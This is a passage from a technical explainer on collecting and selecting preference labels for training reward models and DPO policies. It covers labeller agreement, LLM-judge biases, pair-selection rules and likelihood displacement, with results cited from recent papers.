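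A judge can easily pass this test by noticing that the texts are the same. Soumik's five AI judges, which could declare ties, showed an order bias (the difference between the shares of choices for the first and second text) of at most 0.04 on identical pairs. The judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) passed every identical-response test on one set of 102 items but still failed both strict tests of usefulness. A pair that differs in a few unimportant words is a harder test, because the judge can't pass just by recognising a copy.

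Swapping the order of answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for long or well-formatted ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's taste in presentation. If longer answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may simply favour length. To find out, the team can write pairs with the same content in different forms. Soumik did this with 30 pairs, each comparing a formatted answer with plain prose. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Several AI judges would therefore agree strongly on such pairs even though the content is the same.

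### Train two reward models on separate labels

To check what its labels teach a reward model, a team can adapt the split-halves method used for essays:

1. Divide the labellers at random into two groups, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels.
2. Sample several responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred new prompts, and have both reward models score them.
3. Subtract each prompt's average score, and correlate what remains.

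Step 3 is necessary because comparisons within a prompt don't show how good its responses are relative to those for other prompts. The two models may also resemble each other because they started from the same language model. To measure this, the team can train two more models with the winners in each half shuffled at random. The correlation between these two should be close to zero, and any correlation above that does not come from the labels.

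A high correlation means that both models learned the same thing about the responses from the labels, but the responses may still differ very little. In a reward model with fixed features, making every difference between responses ten times smaller does the same to the true score gaps and the errors in the scores, so the correlation doesn't change. The team should therefore also track the spread of scores within each prompt. Both groups may also prefer longer responses, so the team should check whether the correlation stays high among responses of similar length.

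To compare two batches, the team needs the same number of labels from each and a common set of responses to score. Responses from the current policy are usually best, because the reward model will have to rank them next.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Teams more often test a reward model by counting how many held-out labels it predicts correctly. The score depends on the labels as well as the model. Even a perfect reward model can't predict which way an undecided labeller will go, so its accuracy on single labels is at most

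$$\tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\,(a - \tfrac12)}$$

where $a$ is the agreement between two labellers. With 70% agreement the limit is 82%, and with 55% it is 66%. An accuracy of 64% would be poor in the first case and nearly perfect in the second.

Accuracy can also be high for the wrong reason. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that read both replies together and learned to prefer the first. If $s(c,r)$ is its score when the chosen reply comes first, and $s(r,c)$ is its score when the chosen reply comes second, then half their difference measures the effect of content and half their sum measures the effect of order. On average, the order effect was 1.5 times as large as the content effect. When the chosen reply always came first, accuracy rose and fell with the order bias. Averaging over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

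*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four possible driving decisions. On 600 new lists, the model put the best decision first 99.5% of the time. But when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless string "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of the 17 base models in the study collapsed in a similar way.

A shift in the model's internal representations caused the collapse. The shift affected preferred and rejected responses alike, and a ranking objective depends only on differences between scores, so it barely penalised the shift. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 units per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model made it collapse too, which is good evidence that the shift was responsible.

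Li and colleagues then compared 17 training runs on ordinary chatbot data. The more accurately a trained model ranked held-out responses, the less often its own samples scored higher than the base model's on an outside reward model (correlation −0.78).

These models ranked responses by their own probability of writing them, so the result may not apply to a separate reward model, which writes nothing and can't collapse like this. The worst failures also came from an objective that kept pushing responses apart long after their order was clear. Standard DPO stopped much sooner and did not collapse, and its samples beat the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs doesn't measure what the policy now writes, so a team also needs to sample new responses and have someone read them.

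### An early batch and a late one

Suppose a team collects 50,000 labels in an early round and 50,000 in a late one. In each round, five people label each of 500 random pairs, so the standard error of the agreement rate is about one percentage point. A week later, the team sends 1,000 pairs back to the people who first labelled them. It also adds 400 pairs with a clear gap of 2 logits, 400 with a hidden mistake and 200 identical pairs. The results below are invented.

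| Check | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between different labellers | 64% | 54% |
| Agreement of labellers with themselves | 68% | 63% |
| Better response chosen, plain gap | 86% | 85% |
| Better response chosen, hidden mistake | 71% | 70% |
| First response chosen, all labels | 51% | 51% |
| First response chosen, identical pairs | 52% | 54% |
| Held-out accuracy of the reward model | 70% | 59% |
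| Correlation between split-half reward models on late responses | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Agreement between labellers has fallen by ten points, and the typical gap between paired responses has fallen from 1.2 logits to 0.6. Careless labelling can't explain the lower agreement. The one-point drop on pairs with a clear winner could be due to chance, and even if real it would reduce agreement by less than one point. Order bias is negligible in both rounds, and the 54% on identical pairs is about one standard error above an even split.

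Labellers still agree with themselves 63% of the time on the late pairs, so we can't conclude that the late responses are equally good. By the variance formula, the standard deviation of their individual probabilities has risen from 0.14 to 0.21. Each labeller still sees an average difference of about 1.1 logits, but they increasingly disagree about which response is better. They also miss the hidden mistake in about 30% of test pairs in both rounds. If hidden mistakes make up more of the remaining differences, labellers will miss more of what matters in the late pairs, so an expert should read some of them.

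The limit on held-out accuracy fell from 76% in the early round to 64% in the late one, and the reward model is about as close to it as before, so the drop in its accuracy is less worrying than it looks. Results from the split-half models, which were trained on equal numbers of labels, suggest that a late label is more useful than an early one for ranking the responses the policy now writes. If the late correlation had been no higher than with shuffled labels, the team would have had no evidence that the reward model was learning anything about those responses from the new batch.

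## Choosing response pairs: near-ties, wide gaps or random

Suppose a team samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. That gives 28 possible pairs per prompt, or 280,000 in all, and the team can label only 10,000 of them. Essay researchers who favour adaptive comparative judgement would pick pairs that look close in quality. For language models, some researchers have argued for pairs that look far apart, and others have found it hard to do better than picking at random.

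Software has to choose pairs by the predicted gap in quality, because nobody knows the true gap before the labelling. Two responses may have nearly the same predicted score even though one is plainly better. The label on such a pair is reliable, and the model could not have predicted it.

### Near-ties, to learn which response is better

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair in the pool. They use the fixed-feature reward model from earlier, in which a pair with feature difference $d$ has a gap of $\eta^\top d$. If a share $\lambda_d$ of the labels goes to that pair, the average information per label is

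$$H(\lambda) = \sum_d \lambda_d\, p_d(1-p_d)\, d\,d^\top$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that one response beats the other. After $n$ labels, the standard error of a pair's estimated gap is $\sqrt{d^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} d\,/\,n}$. Zhao and Jun choose the shares that make the worst ratio of standard error to gap as small as possible:

$$\min_\lambda \max_d \frac{\sqrt{d^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} d}}{|\eta^\top d|}$$

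Many standard designs leave out the denominator, so they keep selecting pairs with wide confidence intervals even when the winner is already clear. With the denominator included, most of the labels are needed to decide near-ties. Some of these labels can go to other pairs, because a label on one pair also narrows the interval for any pair that differs in similar ways.

The true weights are unknown, so Zhao and Jun also propose a simple greedy rule that uses estimates. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the confidence interval. The result is how much the half-width must still shrink before the interval excludes zero, and the pair with the largest result gets the next label. Here are three invented pairs.

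| Pair | Estimated gap | Half the interval's width | Left to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Selecting the pair with the widest interval would give pair A, whose winner is already settled. Selecting the closest pair would give B, while the greedy rule gives C.

The saving can be large when only a few pairs are close. For example, 100 pairs might each depend on a different feature, with a gap of 1 logit for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Without constants and logarithms, Zhao and Jun's result gives about 10,000 labels for a rule that only narrows intervals and about 200 for the greedy rule.

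They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's preference data, using a small frozen language model to supply the features. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule gave more accurate predictions on held-out pairs than random choice and four other methods. Always choosing the closest predicted pair improved accuracy slowly at first but eventually came close to the greedy rule. The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave the highest average ratings to the picks of the model trained with the greedy rule, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

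Choosing pairs only for their closeness can give poor results. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, using the experimental design above instead of the greedy rule. The hard pairs were near-duplicates, with gaps below 0.1 logits and feature differences only 0.15 times as long as those of the easy pairs, and nearly all of them differed in the same way. Each label on a hard pair carried roughly a fortieth as much information as a label on an easy one. The rule that always chose the closest pair used most of its labels on the hard pairs and did worst of all, far behind random choice.

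In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo (2024) found a similar problem in real data. Choosing the pairs a reward model was most uncertain about produced redundant samples, and also favouring varied prompts reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68%. The evidence for near-ties therefore supports choosing pairs that are unresolved and also differ from those already labelled. It covers only reward models, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a policy gains from the improvement.

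### Wide gaps, to improve the policy

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from a pair of responses even if neither is better than its own, as long as one is better than the other. They first showed this with a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, averaged 5.9 bold headings per response.

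| Training | Bold headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings moved its output towards three headings. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two trained it to add more headings, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had the same number of headings, DPO barely changed the model. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can overshoot when the pairs don't indicate how many headings are too many.

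The effects were much smaller on ordinary measures of quality. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised the average to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2. Geng and colleagues also trained the 8B model on pairs of responses from older, weaker models. Imitating the better response in each pair lowered the average to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

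The most practical result comes from Geng and colleagues' work with Tülu 3, an openly documented 8B model. Its developers had generated many of the responses in its preference data with models of around 70 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3B model with answers from a 1.5B model of the same family, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. The model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. As long as the preferred responses were not much worse than those of the model being trained, the size of the quality gap within each pair mattered most.

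Choosing by model size requires no judge, but it means comparing the same two models every time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked for wide gaps in a more varied pool. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote a response, and a set of small neural networks scored every response. The average score is the predicted reward $\hat r$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how uncertain the prediction is. The plausible range for each response runs from $\hat r - \beta\sigma$ to $\hat r + \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets the width.

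Two new rules use these ranges to look for a wide gap:

- DeltaUCB compares the top of one response's range with the bottom of another's, and picks the pair with the largest difference.
- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random plausible scores for the responses, then picks one response with the highest draw and another with the lowest.

A large language model labelled each chosen pair by scoring both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The small networks learned from each batch before the next. To compare selection rules, Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting dataset to train both a policy, with DPO, and a separate reward model. The next table gives gains over the starting model, in percentage points. The policy's gain is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is on RewardBench 2.

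| Pair the rule chooses | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two responses that both look excellent | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, every time | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

(Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.)

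The wide-gap rules trained far better policies than random choice did. The strength of the preferred responses can't fully explain this, because the rule that picked two excellent-looking responses also supplied strong preferred responses, yet it did worse than random. About half of the gain from DRTS came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge, but on the other three benchmarks DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

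Melikidze and colleagues say that their method can match or beat others with one-sixth of the data. This holds up well for DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules produced better policies than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models needed 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, only a third fewer. The method also reduces labelling but not computing, because 30 models have to answer every prompt.

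Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, compared gaps of different sizes directly. Their prompts contain several constraints, such as a limit of 200 words. If the preferred response breaks a constraint, they reverse that constraint in the prompt (to "at least 200 words") so that the response satisfies every constraint. The gap is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks.

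| Constraints on which the pair differs | SysBench: constraints satisfied | SysBench: instructions followed in full | Multi-IF: accuracy in the third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 or more | 83.2% | 69.9% | 61.3% |

Training on pairs with the smallest gap gave the worst results throughout, but it still improved the model a lot from the 71.9% of SysBench constraints it satisfied before training. Widening the gap beyond two constraints added little on SysBench but continued to help on Multi-IF. Huang and colleagues credit the advantage of wider gaps to fewer wrong labels. The language model that checks the constraints sometimes makes mistakes, and one mistake can easily spoil a pair that differs on a single constraint. But each label on a pair with a wider gap also gave information about more constraints, and the experiment can't separate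 these two explanations.

### Random choice, and the rule it beat

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of the best-known selection rules for DPO, and later papers describe it in opposite ways. The rule first selects prompts on which the policy's responses vary a lot. The policy then writes two responses to each prompt, and the rule selects the pairs with the largest predicted gap in DPO's implicit reward, so it avoids predicted near-ties.

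Choosing pairs with wide predicted gaps is meant to catch the policy's confident mistakes. When the policy predicts a gap of 2 logits, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 if the label agrees and 0.88 if it disagrees. The labels have to be good, because a careless label looks just like a confident mistake. Muldrew and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as labellers by having each judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-3.5 repeated its choice only about 60% of the time and GPT-4 more than 90%, so they used GPT-4. Choosing pairs this way raised the win rates of models with about a billion parameters by 1% to 6% on average.

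*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of rule with newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and a judge labelled pairs chosen either by the rule or at random. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to stronger reward models and the GPT-5 family. Win rates compare each trained model with the same model before DPO and are averaged over several runs.

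| Task and judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instruction following, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instruction following, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
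| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% |

Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Several of the exceptions come from unstable training, where some random runs collapsed. A high win rate can also be meaningless. In one Gemma-2B run, it rose above 70% while all 16 sampled responses were empty. On the harmlessness task with the two weaker judges, active selection did protect Gemma-2B from losing general ability, which is useful if a team has to rely on such a judge.

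Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify. It matters less if people supply the labels, since three minutes is short compared with the time they need to read the responses, but it is still wasted if the selected pairs are no better than random ones.

The rule selects uncertain prompts and then the widest predicted gaps, although Oh and colleagues call it "uncertainty-based". Their result therefore isn't evidence about near-ties. It doesn't contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback* either, because the predictions and the pool of responses were very different. At the start of DPO the policy is identical to the reference model, so it predicts a gap of exactly zero for every pair, and the rule can't distinguish between pairs until training has changed the policy. The networks in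 *ActiveUltraFeedback* learned to predict quality from labels, and the pool contained responses from 30 different models.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) may have tested the near-tie version by accident. One of its comparison methods is attributed to Muldrew and colleagues but described as choosing pairs with *low* confidence. If it was run as described, it chose predicted near-ties. After four rounds of 300 labels, this method beat random choice in four of six combinations of model and task. The exceptions were both models on competition mathematics, where it did slightly worse. On physics questions, Qwen3-4B reached 51.3% with this method and 44.1% with random pairs.

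These conditions favoured near-ties. GPT-5 had the correct answers when it labelled the pairs, so two responses that seemed nearly equal to the policy could still be one right answer and one wrong one. Two equally sympathetic replies to a user panicking about a presentation don't differ in this way.

### Estimating a reward and moving a policy

The experiments conflict less once we separate two goals. A team training a reward model wants to estimate what people value, while a team using DPO wants each label to move the policy towards better responses. A label that is useful for one goal can be of little use for the other.

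At the start of DPO, every label pushes the policy towards the winner with a weight of one half. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the pushes towards it and away from it partly cancel, and the average push towards the better response is

$$\tfrac12\,p - \tfrac12\,(1-p) = p - \tfrac12$$

The variance around this average is $p(1-p)$, which is also the Fisher information about the gap. The unpredictability that makes a near-tie informative about a reward therefore adds noise when the aim is to update the policy.

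| True gap in logits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the worse response | 48% | 38% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Information about the gap | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Average push towards the better response | 0.025 | 0.122 | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.453 |

For pairs whose responses differ equally in other respects, widening the gap from 0.1 to 2 logits cuts the information by more than half but makes the average push 15 times as strong. Wide gaps are therefore better for moving a policy in the right direction quickly.

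They also suit a policy because its mistakes on near-ties lose little quality. If two responses are 0.1 logits apart, a policy that writes the worse one loses only 0.1 logits. Zhao and Jun give a wrong winner the same weight at a gap of 0.1 as at a gap of 3, which makes sense for someone who wants the full ranking.

Wide gaps eventually lose their advantage. Suppose people prefer warm replies to cold ones 88% of the time. Once the policy assigns them a gap of 2 logits, the frequent small updates towards warmth cancel out the rare large ones against it, and more pairs of this kind don't improve the policy. The team then needs closer pairs to learn how people trade warmth against other qualities, such as brevity. A project may therefore need wide gaps in its earlier rounds and near-ties in its later ones, although none of these experiments tested such a schedule.

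The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* fit this account. Pairs with the most uncertain outcome produced a good reward model but the worst policy in the table. Always preferring one Qwen model to another produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since it learned only what separates those two models. Random pairs produced a reasonable reward model, probably because they were varied. DRTS and DeltaUCB produced both good reward models and good policies, but they could choose pairs with wide gaps without losing variety because the pool had 30 models.

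A team training a reward model should therefore choose unresolved pairs that differ in many ways, and a team using DPO should start with pairs that differ widely in quality. If either team can't yet predict quality well, random choice is a sensible default.

### When both responses lose probability

Training on near-duplicate pairs with DPO can do harm. The DPO loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. It can decrease even when both probabilities fall, as long as the loser's falls further, and the lost probability then goes to other responses.

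Suppose a policy has a single adjustable weight, for how negative an answer is. It can answer a question with "Never", which scores 2 for negativity, "No", which scores 1, or "Yes", which scores −1. The weight starts at zero, so each answer has a probability of one third. We then train the policy to prefer "No" to "Never", which it can do only if the weight becomes negative. At a weight of −1, the probabilities are as follows.

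| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 4% |
| No | 33% | 11% |
| Yes | 33% | 84% |

"No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", just as the training intended. But the policy mostly answers "Yes", which nobody preferred.

In 2024 Noam Razin and others showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens in real language models. In one experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes". In another, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs of responses with similar internal representations, and filtering out those pairs largely prevented it.

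Near-duplicates can do a lot of damage, even though each one produces only a small update, because training repeats the updates until the two responses are clearly apart. The near-duplicates from earlier differ by only a tenth of a unit in sympathy and in detail, so the weights have to change by 5 and −5 to create a gap of 1 logit between them. For two other responses that differ by a full unit on each feature, the same change shifts the gap by 10 logits. If the label was an arbitrary choice between equals, the policy will have learned a very strong preference that has no basis.

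Later work has found that preferred responses can lose probability even when the pairs aren't near-duplicates, for example in Li and colleagues' collapsed models. One remedy is to add a term to the DPO objective that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, as Xu and colleagues did. This protects the preferred response but doesn't fix a meaningless label. A team can also compare the responses' internal representations to remove near-duplicates before labelling, and monitor the probability of preferred responses during training.

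The filter should remove pairs based on how similar the responses are, not on the predicted gap in quality. Removing every pair with a small gap would also discard the near-ties between quite different responses that a reward model needs. The filter should also keep pairs with a small but important difference, such as a missing "not" in medical advice, if a quick check can find them. These pairs may need a reward model or special handling, since DPO could still shift probability to the wrong place.

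### How wide a gap selection can find

The gap between two selected responses can't be wider than the range of quality in the pool. Suppose the current policy's responses to a prompt have normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Two random responses then differ by 0.34 logits on average, and the better one wins about 58% of the time. If the team sampled eight responses and already knew which were the best and the worst, those two would differ by 0.85 logits on average, and the better one would win about 70% of the time. That would be a real improvement, but it would require six extra samples.

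But the team has to predict which responses are best and worst, and predictions are poor when responses are close. If predictions correlate with true quality at only 0.5, the average gap in true quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored response is about 0.5 logits. This is not much wider than the gap in a random pair, and the responses with extreme scores may be the ones whose quality the reward model has misjudged. Poor prediction is one plausible reason why random choice did so well in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where all the responses came from one policy.

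If 30 models supplied the responses and their quality had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the best and worst would be about 6 logits apart, and even rough predictions of quality would usually be enough to find a pair with a wide gap. A team whose policy has become repetitive will therefore probably gain more from new sources of responses than from a better rule for choosing among those it has.

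## Widening the candidates, changing the question or stopping

The right remedy depends on why labellers disagree. If the responses are near-duplicates, the team needs different candidates. If labellers are missing a real difference, it needs another judge or a more specific question. More labels of the same kind won't solve either problem, and if people have no preference, buying even a very large number of labels may not be worthwhile.

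### When the samples are near-duplicates

The simplest way to widen the range of quality among the candidates is to sample more responses per prompt, but the range grows slowly. With a spread of 0.3 logits, sampling 64 responses instead of eight widens the average gap between the best and the worst only from 0.85 logits to about 1.4.

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, found that extra samples can even make the trained model less varied. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on its own solutions to mathematics problems for up to six rounds. Software checked the final answers, and DPO taught the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. To preserve variety, Qin and colleagues added solutions from all earlier rounds to the pool and chose training examples one at a time, picking whichever solution added the most variety to those already chosen. Choosing for variety alone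 lowered accuracy, probably because it favoured strange, poor solutions, so they first removed extreme outliers.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The variety score is higher when correct solutions share fewer phrases.

| Solutions sampled per problem | Method | Variety score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 0.345 | 70.4% |
| 50 | Standard | 0.309 | 71.8% |
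| 50 | Earlier rounds added | 0.348 | 71.6% |
| 50 | Varied examples chosen | 0.440 | 71.6% |
| 50 | Both changes | 0.448 | 72.2% |

Sampling 50 solutions instead of 10 reduced variety under the standard method, possibly because more problems then had both correct and incorrect solutions to train on. Choosing varied examples and adding earlier rounds together made variety 45% higher than under the standard method with 50 samples. On harder problems, variety rose by 13%, again with no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from choosing varied examples, and adding earlier rounds did little by itself.

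A team can also train the policy to be more varied, so that the next round's samples differ. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses DPO compares. The method samples many responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and sets aside a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the rarest response in the high-scoring group to the most common one in the low-scoring group. Ordinary DPO would compare the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. A response counts as rare if, for example, the model was unlikely to write it or its words seldom appear in the other responses.

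In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues had each model invent 10,000 characters with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. They counted the distinct names, cities and occupations as shares of the valid outputs. These shares averaged 24.1% before training, 8.5% after DPO with fresh samples at every step, and 54.1% after the diverse version, with about the same quality score. In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. The diverse version's lists were 74.6% more varied than ordinary DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower.

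More varied responses don't necessarily differ more in quality. Every valid character in the first test earned the same reward, so the model was learning to prefer rare names to common ones of equal merit. Labellers would probably split evenly between two such characters. A reward model would still benefit, since it learns more from varied near-ties than from near-duplicates.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, leave the training objective alone and change how the pairs are sampled. Half of the pairs are two ordinary samples from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further away from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. If $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference model give to each possible next token, these two versions use

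$$(1+\tau)\,h - \tau\,h_{\text{ref}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\tau)\,h + \tau\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The first version exaggerates what the policy has learned so far, and the second partly undoes it.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model in place of human labellers. In the second round of DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. Its final reward was −9.80, compared with −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and its KL divergence was 25.0, compared with 35.2. Generating each pair takes 1.5 times as much compute, which matters little when people provide the labels. PILAF has no effect in the first round, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

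PILAF probably helps least where responses are already alike. In theory, its two versions of the policy multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r}$ and $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the reward implied by DPO. If that reward is accurate and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ logits, the average qualities of the two versions differ by $2\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ is 1, the average gap within a pair grows from 1.1 logits under ordinary sampling to 2.1 with PILAF, but when $\sigma$ is 0.3, it grows only from 0.34 to 0.37.

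### The cost of looking outside the policy

Responses from earlier checkpoints or other models can supply much wider gaps, as the pool of 30 models did in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but they may teach distinctions that the policy no longer needs. Suppose a policy has learned to always answer the user who is panicking about a presentation with sympathy, and its answers now differ only slightly in practical detail. A blunt answer from an early checkpoint would clearly lose to a current one. But if both contain the same practical detail, the label shows only that sympathy is better, and collecting more such labels wouldn't help a reward model rank the current answers.

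An old answer that is just as sympathetic but much more detailed would be far more useful, because a team learns more about the value of detail from each label when the responses differ more in detail. The team should look for outside responses that match the current ones on qualities whose value is settled and differ on those whose value is not.

Experiments with responses from outside the current policy have had mixed results. Rejected responses from the initial model helped in Wang and colleagues' self-training experiment, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment, training a reward model only on other models' responses made it less accurate on the policy's own. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of PILAF with other methods, the method that paired each current response with one from the reference model ended with the lowest reward (−10.51). It also used a different training objective, so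 the pairing may not be the reason. Outside responses seem safest as a supplement to on-policy pairs. To stop the policy from losing settled qualities, a team can keep old labels in the training mixture, which requires no new labelling.

### When the judge is the limit

If labellers overlook a wrong dose in advice about medicines, more varied advice won't help them notice it. A stronger judge might, and the team can save money by using that judge only where needed.

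Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small model to compare two responses and to estimate how unfamiliar each pair was, given its training data. They sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Pairs sent to the stronger judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
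|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| About 43%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| About 43%, the most unfamiliar | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

An unfamiliar pair, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, may still have a plainly better response, and a familiar pair may be evenly matched. Xu and colleagues send only unfamiliar pairs to the stronger judge, because they expect it to add little where people's preferences are divided. Both benchmarks have a known right answer for each pair, so the results show that a stronger judge can find hidden differences, but not that it can choose between equally good responses.

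Routing also modestly improved the policy trained with these judgements. Sending 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an automatic judge, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about the same number of comparisons, chosen at random, gave 28.5%.

Exam boards can similarly refer disputes to a principal moderator, a senior examiner who settles them. Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 comparisons of ten essays and sent the pairs with the least agreement to a simulated moderator. The moderator's decisions corrected two of the three neighbouring pairs that had been in the wrong order.

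Gray and colleagues counted each of the moderator's choices as 1,000 wins. That is harmless in their model, which treats every pair separately, but in a Bradley–Terry model 1,000 wins to none would imply a gap of about 7 logits or more. Xu and colleagues take a similar risk by treating the stronger judge's verdict as almost certain unless it declares a tie. An expert who finds one response slightly better should be able to record that the difference is slight, or training will turn it into a very large reward gap.

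### Asking about one quality at a time

Labellers may split evenly between two replies because one is warmer and the other more detailed. If the team asks separately which reply is warmer and which is more detailed, it may get two clear answers instead of one that looks random. If the replies are near-duplicates, labellers would probably still split almost evenly on both questions, so asking separately can help the team tell near-duplicates from replies with different strengths.

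Gray and colleagues developed a version of comparative judgement for this purpose. Judges compare two pieces of work on each criterion. The model estimates the probability that one piece beats the other on each criterion, then combines the estimates using weights from the marking scheme. Their data came from student essays marked for content, organisation and language, and from web pages marked on three other criteria. Simulated judges based their choices on the original marks plus some random variation. With the official weights, the best criterion-by-criterion version did at least as well as a single overall judgement, and sometimes better. When Gray and colleagues varied the weights, no criterion-by-criterion version beat the overall judgement. The main reason to ask separate questions is therefore the explanation they provide.

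A small study by Rushton and Crisp (2024), *A new Comparative Judgement (CJ) approach*, found a similar result with people. Ten assessors judged exam scripts both overall and by criterion. The two rankings correlated strongly, and there was some evidence that judging by criterion led assessors to consider more features of the scripts. However, the assessors did not find judging by criterion much easier.

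Unlike an exam, preference data has no official set of weights for different qualities. So knowing that one reply is warmer and the other more detailed doesn't tell us which one people want. The team still needs some overall judgements to estimate how much each quality matters.

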